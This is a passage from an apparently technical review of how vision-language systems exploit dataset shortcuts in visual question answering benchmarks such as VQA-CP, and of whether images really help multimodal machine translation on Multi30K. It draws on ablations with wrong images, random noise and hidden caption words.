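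| System | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP v2 test | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, following training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random, with frequencies inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Standard network | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Standard network, top answer discarded | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
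| Network with random-image penalty | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

The inverted random guesser scored higher on yes/no and number questions than every published method in the comparison. Discarding the network's top-scoring answer nearly doubled its yes/no score but more than halved its accuracy on the held-out questions.

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings, or decided when to stop training, by checking accuracy on the test set. This made such shortcuts hard to notice, because even a method with no explicit rule for reversing answers could end up with settings that reversed them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had explained that a proper validation set was hard to make because its answer frequencies would have to differ from those of both training and test, which makes little sense when the only answers are "yes" and "no".

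Researchers also retrained the method on VQA v2 to check for losses on ordinary data. But the paired images in VQA v2 make opposite answers about equally common, so the method has much less of a preference to reverse. The random-image penalty lowered the score by 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2. The ordinary-data scores in the previous table therefore understate the losses the methods may have caused.

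Teney and colleagues did find signs of a real benefit. With a weaker penalty, accuracy on the "other" questions rose from 43.95% to 45.99% on the test set but fell from 55.66% to 53.40% on the held-out set. They recommended judging methods on the "other" questions alone and testing the same trained model on both kinds of data.

### Visual grounding with the wrong regions

Another group of methods tried to improve visual grounding, which means basing answers on the relevant part of the image. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, which uses maps of where people looked, for only 6% of the training data. HINT measures how much a small change in each image region's features would change the probability of the correct answer, then trains the network to rank the regions by this sensitivity in the same order as people rank them by importance. A related method, SCR,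 penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether better grounding was responsible by training the same network with the wrong regions. One version reversed the human importance scores, so the network was trained to rely on what people had ignored. Two others assigned importance at random, either once or again on every pass through the data.

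| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the four versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right, and the relevant-region version agreed with each of the others on about 90% of the test set.

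Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by regularisation, which kept the network from fitting its training data so closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76%, and on VQA v2's validation set from 64.4% to roughly 60%. The network had partly lost the answer frequencies it learned in training, which helps only when the test frequencies are different. Researchers later found a similar regularisation effect in translation with images.

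To test this explanation, they tried a penalty that uses no information about the image regions:

*L* = BCE(*P*, correct answers) + BCE(*P*, **0**),

where *P* holds the network's predicted scores and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. The second term pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%, almost the same as SCR.

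This simple penalty also helps to rule out another explanation, that training on the questions with human attention maps might have leaked information about the test set. Teney and colleagues had noticed that those questions happened to have answer frequencies closer to the test set's. But the penalty also raised accuracy to 48.2% when Shrestha and colleagues applied it to the whole training set, which involved no such selection.

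Networks trained with HINT or SCR relied on relevant regions more often with the human maps than with the wrong ones, but this did not improve accuracy. Even with the human maps, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Better grounding may still be useful despite these results. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features in these experiments often lacked the information needed to answer the question. If an object detector has missed a hat, a network trained to rely on the region around the hat still cannot determine the hat's colour. They found that grounding methods could be much more effective when the features used in training and testing contained the relevant information.

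### Tests for other kinds of shortcut

VQA-CP changes only the relationship between a question's opening words and its answer. Three later tests cover more kinds of shortcuts or make it harder to score well by simply reversing that relationship.

*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021) introduced GQA-OOD, which keeps the GQA training set but reports accuracy separately for evaluation questions whose answers are rare or common among similar questions. A method that always avoids the usual answer may do better on the rare answers, but its lower accuracy on the common ones will appear in the same results.

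Some shortcuts combine words in the question with objects in the image. If the question contains "sport" and the image contains a racket, "tennis" is a good guess, but it is wrong if the person is playing badminton. A question-only model cannot use such shortcuts, so a low blind score does not rule them out. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadene and colleagues, 2021) searched the VQA v2 training data for rules of this kind and built VQA-CE from the validation questions on which the rules give wrong answers. Methods designed for VQA-CP did little to improve accuracy on these questions.

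*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces VQA-VS, which has nine test sets, each with a different shift from the training data. The shifts involve question types or keywords, objects in the image, or combinations of the two. A method tailored to one kind of shortcut can therefore do well on one test set and badly on another.

All these tests depend on knowing the answer frequencies in the training data. These are hard to determine for current vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and images. Brown and colleagues note that most benchmarks for such models come with only a test set. They treat VQA-CP as a test of whether biased training data stops a model from generalising, which is a different problem from flaws in the test set.

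Researchers are still trying to train models to rely less on text. Singla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on questions about 440 images. Accuracy rose on all four of their sets of rewritten or new questions and on a set of images from outside the benchmark. They interpret the gains as reduced reliance on textual priors, but the model may simply have become better at difficult questions. The open models had answered few of the questions correctly without images, so training had few correct text-only guesses to remove.

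## Translation with images and the text-only systems that matched it

Most of the early evidence on how much images help translation comes from one dataset, Multi30K, and the contests that the Conference on Machine Translation held on it in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

### Multi30K

*Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and Sima'an, 2016) contains 31,014 photographs from Flickr30K, an English captioning dataset, each with one caption translated into German by professional translators. The contests used 29,000 of these for training, 1,014 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The organisers added French translations in 2017 and Czech ones in 2018, along with new test sets.

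The captions are short and literal. A typical one is "A brown dog is running after the black dog", and the English captions average 11.9 words. Specia, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *A Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation and Crosslingual Image Description*, were surprised that systems could learn to translate into German from so few sentences. They took this as a sign that the captions were much simpler, and probably more repetitive, than the news articles in other translation contests.

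The French and Czech translators saw the photographs, but the translators of the German training set saw only the English text. Their choice of words could therefore depend on the photograph *v* only through the caption *x*. For a German translation *y*,

*p*(*y*|*x*, *v*) = *p*(*y*|*x*).

A system that learned these probabilities perfectly would gain nothing from the image. People later corrected the German translations in the validation and 2016 test sets while looking at the images, so a few of those translations do depend on the image.

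### How the image enters a translation system

A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the English words into vectors *h*₁, …, *h*_T, and a decoder, which produces the translation one word at a time. Before producing each word, the decoder uses attention to give more weight to the English words most relevant to it. An existing image-recognition network converts the photograph into either one global vector *v* or a grid of vectors, one for each region.

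The simplest way to add the image is to let *v* set the starting state of the encoder or decoder. Dublin City University's 2016 system started its decoder from

*s*₀ = *f*(*h*_T + *g*(*v*)),

where *f* and *g* are small learned networks. The decoder receives the image once, before the first word, and has to retain whatever it will need later. Other systems turn *v* into an extra "word" and place it next to the real ones.

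Double attention gives the decoder access to the image throughout. For each new word *j*, it calculates one weighted average over the English words and another over the image regions *v_l*:

*c_j* = Σ_i *α_ij h_i*,  *d_j* = Σ_l *β_lj v_l*.

When the decoder translates "bat", it can in principle give the player's hands most of the weight it assigns to the image. But it has to learn which region matters from 29,000 captions, and nothing in the data marks that region.

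A gate controls how much of the image the system mixes in. In the version that later became important,

*H* = *H*_text + *Λ* ⊙ *Wv*,

where *H*_text holds the encoded sentence, *Wv* is the image vector resized to match, and each entry of *Λ* is a learned number between 0 and 1. If a text value is 0.5 and the image value is 0.4, a gate of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a gate of 0 leaves the text value as it was. Gates can also act on the decoder's scores for possible output words, to suppress *chauve-souris* when the picture shows a baseball game. Grönroos, Huet and colleagues (2018), in *The MeMAD Submission to the WMT18 Multimodal Translation Task*, found that such a gate failed if the image alone controlled it, because it suppressed the same words throughout the sentence. They had to let the decoder's current state influence it too.

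Finally, the "imagination" method uses the image only as a training exercise. As *CUNI System for the WMT18 Multimodal Translation Task* (2018) describes it, the system learns to predict the image vector from the encoded words,

*v̂* = *W*₂ max(0, *W*₁ Σ_i *h_i*),

while it also learns to translate. The contests counted these systems as multimodal, although they translate new sentences without the picture.

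### The 2016 contest

The best systems in 2016 were phrase-based. They assembled candidate translations from stored phrases and re-ranked them, in some cases using image features. The table compares text-only systems with image-using counterparts for English to German. Sheffield re-ranked the output of a system like the organisers' text-only baseline, so the table compares Sheffield's system with that baseline.

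| System | METEOR, text only | METEOR, with images | BLEU, text only | BLEU, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mans, phrase-based | 53.2 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Sheffield, phrase-based | 52.5 | 52.6 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| Dublin, neural | 49.7 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
| Le Mans and Barcelona, neural | 49.2 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 27.8 |

Images made almost no difference to the phrase-based systems' scores. Sheffield's output differed from the baseline's on 260 of the 1,000 test sentences, but METEOR rose by only 0.1, so the changes must have done about as much harm as good by that measure. In the neural systems, which used the image during translation, METEOR fell. Dublin's BLEU score rose, though, so differences of about a point between two systems may depend on the choice of metric.

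### Metrics and human judges in 2017

The official text-only baseline in 2017 was weak. It scored 41.9 METEOR for German, while the text-only system from Le Mans and Barcelona scored 53.8. Almost every submission beat the baseline, but this is little evidence that images help. Comparing systems from the same team is more useful, and three teams submitted both text-only and image-based systems.

The organisers also asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how well a translation preserved the meaning. The judges saw the English sentence, the photograph and one system's translation, but not the reference translation.

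| Team and target language | METEOR, text only | METEOR, with images | Judges, text only | Judges, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mans and Barcelona, German | 53.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 77.8 |
| Prague, German | 49.2 | 47.1 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| Prague with extra data, German | 51.0 | 50.2 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Oregon State, German | 50.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Le Mans and Barcelona, French | 70.1 | 72.1 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
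| Prague, French | 67.0 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| Oregon State, French | 68.3 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 60.8 |

In German, the Prague and Oregon State teams each scored higher on METEOR without images. The joint Le Mans and Barcelona team scored 0.2 points lower without them, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the judges rated its system with images almost 13 points above its text-only one. Across all the entries, the judges ranked systems that used images first and second in German, and second and third in French, behind a text-only system. Elliott and colleagues' report on the contest concluded that people often seemed to prefer multimodal systems and that the metrics did not reflect this preference.

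Metrics and judges can disagree for good reason. If a system translates a baseball bat as the animal, METEOR and BLEU count only one wrong word. Against a 12-word reference, that translation may match 11 words, while a correct translation that is worded differently may match only eight and score much worse. A judge who can see the photograph will prefer the correct translation.

But the paired systems give only mixed support for the idea that judges were rewarding the use of images. Judges significantly preferred the version with images in three of the seven pairs and the text-only version in one (Prague's German system with extra data). The other three differences were not significant. Each system received only about 300 to 370 judgements, fewer than the recommended 500, and Elliott and colleagues called the results preliminary. They also could not explain why judges disliked the text-only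 system from Le Mans and Barcelona.

The system in second place in German used the imagination method, so it translated the test sentences without the photographs that the judges could see. It had also trained on extra text and captions. The judges gave it a score of 74.1, compared with 59.7 for the same team's system without the extra data. The extra data was especially useful for unfamiliar words. On the 161 test sentences containing a word missing from the Multi30K training set, the system with extra data beat every other system by at least 2.5 METEOR points.

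### Why the 2018 winner won

The judges' preference for the Le Mans and Barcelona team's system with images did not recur the next year. *Findings of the Third Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Barrault, Bougares and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team's new text-only systems scored 51.5 METEOR in German and 59.8 in French, while its new multimodal systems scored 51.4 and 59.9. The judges gave the text-only versions slightly higher raw scores in both languages, but the differences were too small to separate the systems.

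A new measure counted how often systems correctly translated ambiguous words. Barrault and colleagues thought the multimodal versions tended to do better on it, and cited Prague's systems as an example. But on the 358 German cases, Prague's multimodal system got only three more right than its text-only one, and the text-only systems from Le Mans and Barcelona each got three more right than their multimodal counterparts.

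One entry did stand out. The system from Grönroos and colleagues won in both German and French, by 6.0 and 3.5 BLEU points. Judges gave its German translations 87.2, close to the 91.7 they gave the human references, and no other system reached 74. It used images, but it had also trained on millions of lines of film subtitles and on COCO captions that an earlier text-only system had translated. Grönroos and colleagues measured what the different parts contributed. These are BLEU scores for French on the 2017 test set:

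| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Text only, trained on Multi30K | 54.0 |
| Text only, with subtitles added | 48.9 |
| Text only, with subtitles, then trained again on captions | 59.7 |
| Text only, newer network, with selected subtitles and translated COCO captions | 61.8 |
| The same, with images | 62.5 |
| Three models with images, combined | 62.7 |
| The same three models, given an average image vector | 62.7 |

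The extra text and the newer network, a Transformer, together raised the score by almost eight points. Adding subtitles alone lowered the score because film dialogue is not much like captions, and the subtitles helped only after the system had trained on captions again. Images added 0.7 points, but the score stayed the same when the system received the same average image vector for every sentence, so the gain did not depend on seeing the right photograph.

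This was a fairly mild way to remove the image, because the system had already seen the average vector in training, where Grönroos and colleagues paired it with subtitles that had no pictures. They found no clear example of an image resolving an ambiguity, but they did find one where the image caused an error. The English sentence referred to a dog's owner as "her". The system correctly wrote the feminine *Besitzerin* without the image, but wrote the masculine *Besitzer* when given the image, which showed a person with short hair and trousers.

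Grönroos and colleagues suspected that their system had learned to ignore images because of its training data. A text-only system had translated the COCO captions, and where a caption was ambiguous without its image, that system had probably chosen the most frequent translation. The results therefore explain why their system won, but they do not rule out that a system trained on better data could use images well.

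In Czech, Prague's imagination system won with 30.6 METEOR, 3.5 points ahead of the same team's text-only system. Neither system received the picture when translating. The imagination method let the team train on additional English captions with photographs, which may account for the difference.

### Models with a readable gate

After 2018, researchers kept publishing multimodal systems that outscored text-only ones on Multi30K. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) began by checking whether the text-only systems had been good enough. The standard Transformer has about 49 million parameters, which is a lot for 29,000 captions. Reducing it to 2.6 million raised BLEU on the 2016 German test from 38.33 to 41.02, while two multimodal systems published in 2020 had scored 39.8 and 39.7. Choosing a suitable size for the text-only network therefore improved the score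 more than the image features in those systems had.

Wu and colleagues then added images to the small network in two ways that made it easy to see how much the network used them. Their first model, Gated Fusion, uses the gate formula given above. Their second, RMMT, searches a collection for the five photographs that best match the English sentence, so it does not need a photograph with each caption. It combines the photographs' vectors by keeping the largest value in each position, then passes the result through the same kind of gate.

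| Model | German 2016 | German 2017 | French 2016 | French 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text-only Transformer | 41.02 | 33.36 | 61.80 | 53.46 |
| Gated Fusion | 41.96 | 33.59 | 61.69 | 54.85 |
| RMMT | 41.45 | 32.94 | 62.12 | 54.39 |

Both models beat the text-only BLEU score in three of the four tests, by up to 1.4 points. RMMT did so even though its search returned the correct photograph in the top five for only 39.6% of the validation captions.

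However, the trained models were in effect translating from the text alone, because their gates reduced the image's contribution to less than a ten-billionth of its size. In Gated Fusion, the average gate value started above 0.5, dropped to about 0.48 after the first pass through the training data and then fell towards zero. In the finished model it was 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ on the 2016 German test, and no entry in either model's gates was above 10⁻¹⁰ on any test set.

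The gates closed as firmly for French as for German, even though the translators of the French training captions had seen the photographs and the German translators had not. The simplest explanation is that the captions usually contained enough information to be translated without the picture.

### Replacing the photographs with noise

If the finished models ignored the image, the image could only have helped them during training. Wu and colleagues proposed that it acted as regularisation. Shrestha and colleagues had found the same effect when they trained VQA networks with the wrong image regions. Random disturbances during training make it harder for a network to overfit, which means partly memorising its training sentences and doing worse on new ones.

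A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a model predicts a number *y* as *w* · *x*, and each input value receives independent random noise *ε* with mean zero and variance *σ*². The expected squared error is then

E[(*y* − *w* · (*x* + *ε*))²] = (*y* − *w* · *x*)² + *σ*²|*w*|².

The extra term grows with the size of the weights *w*, so training with noise favours small weights. Weight decay, a standard regularisation method, adds a penalty of the same form directly. The formula is only a rough guide to what images might do, because translation networks are not linear and a photograph's features stay the same each time its caption comes up in training.

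Wu and colleagues replaced the image features with random numbers and retrained three models: Gated Fusion, a double-attention model and an imagination model. Testing the three models on three test sets in two languages gave 18 comparisons. The models with real image features beat the text-only network in 14 of them, and the models with random numbers did so in 13. The models with real features scored higher than those with random numbers in ten comparisons and lower in eight. The average gain over the text-only network was 0.26 BLEU points with real features and 0.24 with random numbers.

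Weight decay improved text-only translation about as much as adding images did. On VaTeX, a dataset of English and Chinese video captions, it raised the text-only network's BLEU score from 35.82 to 36.32, while the four multimodal models scored between 36.05 and 36.35. Wu and colleagues also tried RMMT on IWSLT'14, a text-only dataset, using photographs from Multi30K. RMMT raised BLEU from 28.62 to 29.03, and weight decay without photographs raised it to 29.14.

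### How far the experiment supports regularisation

The noise experiment is strong evidence that the content of the photographs did not produce the average gain on Multi30K, but weaker evidence that regularisation did. Regularisation would explain why images and noise appeared to help equally, but so would chance, if neither really helped. The 18 comparisons are not independent, since all three models are compared with the same text-only score on each test. If that score was a little low by chance, all three would appear to have gained.

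The METEOR scores add to this doubt. In German, every multimodal model scored below the text-only network on every test set, although a network that overfits less should normally do better on both metrics. In French, most METEOR scores rose, and Wu and colleagues suggested that images mattered more there because the French translators had seen them. Their noise results weaken that explanation, since models trained with noise also beat the text-only network on METEOR in eight of nine French comparisons.

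They also looked for a direct sign of regularisation in the size of the networks' weights. For German, the overall size of the weights in Gated Fusion was 97.7% of the text-only network's with real images and 95.2% with noise. Smaller weights are consistent with regularisation, but the reduction is small and comes from one model in one language.

In *Vision Matters When It Should*, Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021) repeated part of the experiment and averaged five training runs for each model, which reduces the influence of chance. Gated Fusion again beat the text-only network on the 2016 German test, by 41.22 to 40.53, and unrelated photographs did not lower its score. But a model that placed the image features alongside the encoded words scored 39.86, below the text-only network. If images act as a regulariser, the benefit must depend on how the model incorporates them.

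Despite the closed gates, these models can use images when the text leaves out information. When Wu and colleagues hid the caption words for visible things, the average gate value in Gated Fusion rose to 0.047, and real photographs improved the translations much more than noise did. Li and colleagues also found that Gated Fusion relied on the photographs after they trained it on captions that did not specify a person's gender.

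## Translation tests with wrong images and missing words

The gates in Wu and colleagues' models made it easy to measure how much image information passed through. Most translation systems have no such gates, so researchers test them by changing the image or the sentence and comparing the translations.

### Swapping the images

Elliott's image awareness measure is the average difference in score between translating captions with their own images and with incongruent ones. In 2018 he applied it to three English-to-German systems trained on Multi30K, using the 1,014 validation captions. Two of the systems reduce the image to a single averaged vector. One uses it to set the decoder's starting state, and the other multiplies the German word vectors by a vector derived from it. The third system uses hierarchical attention, a form of double attention that also weights the text and the image for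 each new German word.

| System | METEOR, right image | METEOR, wrong images | *p*-value for METEOR | *p*-value for the reference translation's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 57.3 | 57.3 | 0.533 | < 0.0001 |
| Starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 | 0.0003 | 0.772 |
| Hierarchical attention | 55.0 | 53.3 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The abstract on the publisher's page for Elliott's paper says that only one of the three systems was sensitive to the swap, while the paper itself says two. His results show two sensitive systems on each measure, but only hierarchical attention was sensitive on both.

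The evidence for the other two systems is also weaker than their *p*-values suggest. Elliott ran a significance test for each of five shuffles of the images and combined the results with Fisher's method:

χ² = −2 Σ ln *p*_i.

This method assumes that the tests are independent, but all five reuse the same right-image scores. For the starting-state system's METEOR scores, χ² was 32.79, which corresponds to a typical *p*-value of exp(−32.79/10) ≈ 0.04 for a single shuffle, above Elliott's threshold of 0.005. The same calculation gives about 0.005 for the multiplication system's probabilities and about one in a million for hierarchical attention's METEOR scores. It is therefore fair to count only one of the three systems, hierarchical attention, as clearly sensitive.

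That system also translated worst of the three, scoring lower with the right images than the others did with wrong ones. For a caption about a man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck, a wrong image led it to mention a Hawaiian shirt, but it failed to translate "Mardi Gras" with either image.

### When the sentence is enough

If swapping the image makes no difference, the system may be unable to use images, or the sentence may already contain everything needed to translate it. Elliott thought the second explanation likely for much of Multi30K. He cited a finding that only 13% of the German evaluation captions needed editing to reflect the image as well as the text, and recommended editing the whole German training set in the same way.

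An average over all captions can hide a real effect. If a share *s* of the captions need the image, and a wrong image costs *d* points on those captions and nothing on the rest, then

image awareness = *s* · *d*.

With *s* = 0.13 and *d* = 5, the average is only 0.65 points, although the system uses the image whenever it needs to.

In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 344 English sentences by whether the text alone determines the Chinese translation. They then translated the sentences using the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B, with and without the images.

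| Sentences | COMET without the image | COMET with the image |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 89.19 | 89.51 |
| Ambiguous word, settled by the rest of the sentence | 87.31 | 87.45 |
| Ambiguous word, settled only by the image | 82.79 | 86.85 |

The third row shows that this model can use images, though it would appear to make almost no use of them on a test containing only the first two kinds of sentence.

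Elliott also suspected that the design of the systems mattered, because the only system sensitive on both measures could attend to separate regions of the image. His test could not determine how much of the result came from the systems and how much from the captions, because that required captions with missing words.

### Hiding words from the caption

In 2019, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues published such a test in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*. They replaced some of the English words with a placeholder, in both the training and the test captions, and trained systems to produce the full French translation. They did this in three ways, shown here on "a lady in a blue dress singing":

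| Words hidden | What the system reads |
|---|---|
| Colours | a lady in a ___ dress singing |
| Visible things | a ___ in a blue ___ singing |
| Everything after the first *k* words (here *k* = 4) | a lady in a ___ ___ ___ |

Hiding colours removes about 3% of the words in Multi30K, while hiding the nouns for visible people and things removes 26%. Cutting captions after the first *k* words removes information whether or not the picture shows it.

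Caglayan and colleagues compared a text-only system with three that used images. The table gives METEOR scores for the text-only system and a double-attention system.

| Caption | Text only | Right image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.6 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Colours hidden | 68.4 | 68.8 | – |
| First 20 words | 69.9 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| First 12 words | 63.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| First 6 words | 39.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
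| First 4 words | 28.6 | 32.3 | 25.9 |
| Visible things hidden | 50.5 | 54.7 | 45.0 |

The last row comes from a different test set, on which the text-only system scored 75.9 with complete captions.

With complete captions, adding the image gave a gain of 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With colours hidden, the gain from the image was significant but small, because most captions were unaffected. On the 247 captions that lost a colour, hierarchical attention improved METEOR by 1.6 points. The two attention systems got 44.5% of the colours right, compared with 36.5% for a system that received the image only in its starting states and 32.5% for the text-only system.

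Images helped more as more of the text was hidden. When every word was hidden, the text gave the system only the caption's length, so with an image it was in effect writing a caption rather than translating. Images added about seven METEOR points in this condition.

When the nouns for visible things were missing, the right image added 4.2 points, while swapping in a wrong one lowered the score by 9.7, to well below the text-only score. The system filled the gaps with things from whatever photograph it received. The effect also appeared in German (a gain of 2.7 and a loss of 6.5) and Czech (a gain of 1.7 and a loss of 4.1). Caglayan and colleagues suggest that these gains were smaller because their systems handled whole words, which works poorly for languages with as many word endings as German and Czech.

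The text-only system filled the gaps from its language prior, translating "a ___ drinks ___ outside on the ___" as a man drinking wine on the pavement. An attention system that also had the photograph correctly described a dog drinking water on the grass.

Hiding the words for visible things lowered the text-only system's score by 25.4 points. Adding the photographs recovered about a sixth of that loss.

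### What the hidden words prove

These results refute the claim that multimodal systems of the time could not use images. The system designs, photographs and image features were the same whether or not the captions were complete. If the features had been useless, or the systems had been unable to combine them with text, the images would not have helped when words were hidden.

Caglayan and colleagues also trained and tested the double-attention system with wrong images, and its advantage disappeared. When given only the first four words of each caption, for example, it scored 28.4, compared with 28.6 for the text-only system. If the images had helped only as regularisation, as Wu and colleagues later proposed for complete captions, the wrong ones should have helped too.

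The same designs gained almost nothing from images when trained and tested on complete captions, so the experiment is consistent with the claim that translating Multi30K did not require images. It also does not show that a system trained on complete captions has learned to use images, since the systems that gained from them had trained on captions with missing words.

In one of Caglayan and colleagues' examples, the English caption contained the typo "song" instead of "son". The ordinary multimodal system translated the typo literally, while the system trained with hidden nouns correctly wrote *enfant* ("child"). Caglayan and colleagues took such cases as a sign that images could make translation more robust to errors in the text. But the second system was given a placeholder in place of the typo, so it only had to fill a gap and did not have to detect the error.

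Caglayan and colleagues had blamed Multi30K's short, simple and repetitive sentences for how little images added to complete captions. Raunak, Choe and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *On Leveraging the Visual Modality for Neural Machine Translation*. They used How2, a collection of subtitled videos whose sentences average 20.6 words, compared with 13 in Multi30K. Their three ways of adding visual features improved translation by 0.47 to 0.68 BLEU points from English to Portuguese, and by 0.19 to 0.56 in the other direction. They concluded that the problem was the quality of the image features, which varied mainly along a few shared directions and did little to distinguish one sentence from another.

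However, longer sentences are a poor test of whether the text suffices, because they usually contain more context and so may need the picture even less. The image features can't have been useless in Multi30K either, since they helped once words were missing. Better features might still help more, and later work examined that possibility.

### Changing words so that they contradict the image

Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Textual Adversaries in Multimodal Machine Translation*, left the image alone and put mistakes in the sentence. They expected a system that made good use of the image to ignore the mistakes and translate the original meaning. From "Two people walking on the beach", they made four kinds of altered sentence:

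- a different number: "Four people walking on the beach"
- a different noun: "Two people walking on the grass"
- swapped noun phrases: "The beach walking on two people"
- a different preposition: "Two people walking through the beach"

They tested the same three designs as Elliott, along with a text-only system. The table shows how METEOR scores changed on the 2017 German test.

| Change | Text only | Starting state | Multiplication | Hierarchical attention |
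|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Wrong image | – | +0.4 | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Different preposition | −6.3 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −5.4 |
| Different noun | −10.4 | −11.1 | −11.2 | −9.4 |
| Swapped noun phrases | −10.5 | −11.0 | −11.2 | −11.2 |
| Different number | −14.6 | −14.0 | −14.8 | −13.2 |

Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott concluded that the systems were mainly translating the text. For example, the hierarchical attention model translated "A city" in "A city paddles an inflatable canoe" as *Eine Stadt*, even though the photograph clearly showed a man.

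The size of the drops is weak evidence for this conclusion because each translation is scored against the reference for the *original* sentence. A faithful translation of "Four people walking on the beach" loses points for including "four". Many users would want that translation, since a system that silently changes the sentence's meaning can also do harm.

Some of the changes also damaged the sentences in other ways. The program treated "a" as a number and changed the following nouns to match, and some of the new numbers, such as "Seventeen", were unknown to the systems. This probably explains part of the surprisingly large drop for numbers. All four kinds of altered sentence were much less natural than the originals when scored by the language model GPT-2. In one case, changing "in the middle of a forest" to "up the middle of a forest" caused the hierarchical attention system to produce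 a translation with fish in place of a waterfall.

The text-only system, a more informative comparison, received the same altered sentences and lost about as much as the systems with images, so the images did little to correct the mistakes. This is compatible with the results for hidden words, because a placeholder marks where a word is missing, while a wrong word looks like any other, and these systems had trained on captions that were generally reliable.

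### Stronger image encoders

*On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better image features would improve translation. Most earlier systems used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015. The paper compared it with the newer Vision Transformer (ViT), which divides the image into small patches and produces a vector for each. The paper also added "selective attention", which lets each word give more weight to the patches most relevant to it. A gate then mixes the result with the text.

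Besides testing complete captions, they hid colour words, six common words for people (such as "man" and "girl"), or up to four nouns, in both training and testing. The results are for the 2016 German test. For the accuracy scores, a word counts as correct only if it has the same form as in the reference, which is strict because "green" has six possible forms in German.

| System | BLEU, complete captions | Hidden colours correct | Hidden words for people correct |
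|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.02 | 25.93% | 59.49% |
| Gate, ResNet | 41.96 | 27.23% | 60.06% |
| Gate, ViT | 41.55 | 35.08% | 66.33% |
| Selective attention, ViT | 41.84 | 51.20% | 73.04% |

On complete captions, the four systems scored within one BLEU point of each other, and the gated system with ResNet, the older encoder, scored highest. With colours hidden, that system gained only 1.3 points over the text-only system, while selective attention with ViT was right almost twice as often as the text-only system. A researcher who chose an encoder by its score on complete captions could easily have picked the one that helped least when the caption lacked information shown in the image.

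Tests with wrong images confirmed that the stronger systems used the content of the photographs. With four nouns hidden, selective attention with ViT scored 27.29 BLEU with the right images and 15.80 with wrong ones, compared with 21.64 for the text-only system. The gated ResNet system's score fell much less, from 21.74 to 20.79. Multi30K was too small to train a useful image encoder from scratch. When Li and colleagues trained the ViT encoder on it, instead of using one already trained on a large image collection, the system scored 19.63 with either right or wrong images.

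Swin outperforms ViT on most computer vision benchmarks, but it did worse here as an image encoder for translation. Li and colleagues attribute this to Swin dividing the image into only 49 patches, compared with 576 for ViT. Their comparison mostly supports this. When they reduced ViT to 49 patches, its accuracy on words for people fell from 74.32% to 68.19%, slightly below Swin's 70.04%. On colours, the reduced ViT was still ahead of Swin, by 48.80% to 43.57%, so the number of patches does not fully explain the difference.

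Li and colleagues found that features from networks trained to detect objects or write captions gave higher BLEU scores than a ViT of similar size when the captions were complete, but not when words were missing. They concluded that scores on the existing tests might not be a good guide to whether a multimodal system works.

Hiding words also has a limitation, because real captions do not have marked gaps. A more natural test uses complete but ambiguous sentences.

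### Wrong images and current models

Researchers now apply Elliott's test to vision-language models that can translate without any training on Multi30K. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words Alone*, had such models translate Chinese social media posts into English. Some posts depended on slang, some on the picture and some on both. A trained language model graded the translations from 0 to 3, and these are the averages for four models:

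| Posts that depend on | No image | Random image | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 2.190 | 2.116 | 2.221 |
| The picture | 1.946 | 1.941 | 2.242 |
| Both | 1.788 | 1.711 | 2.020 |

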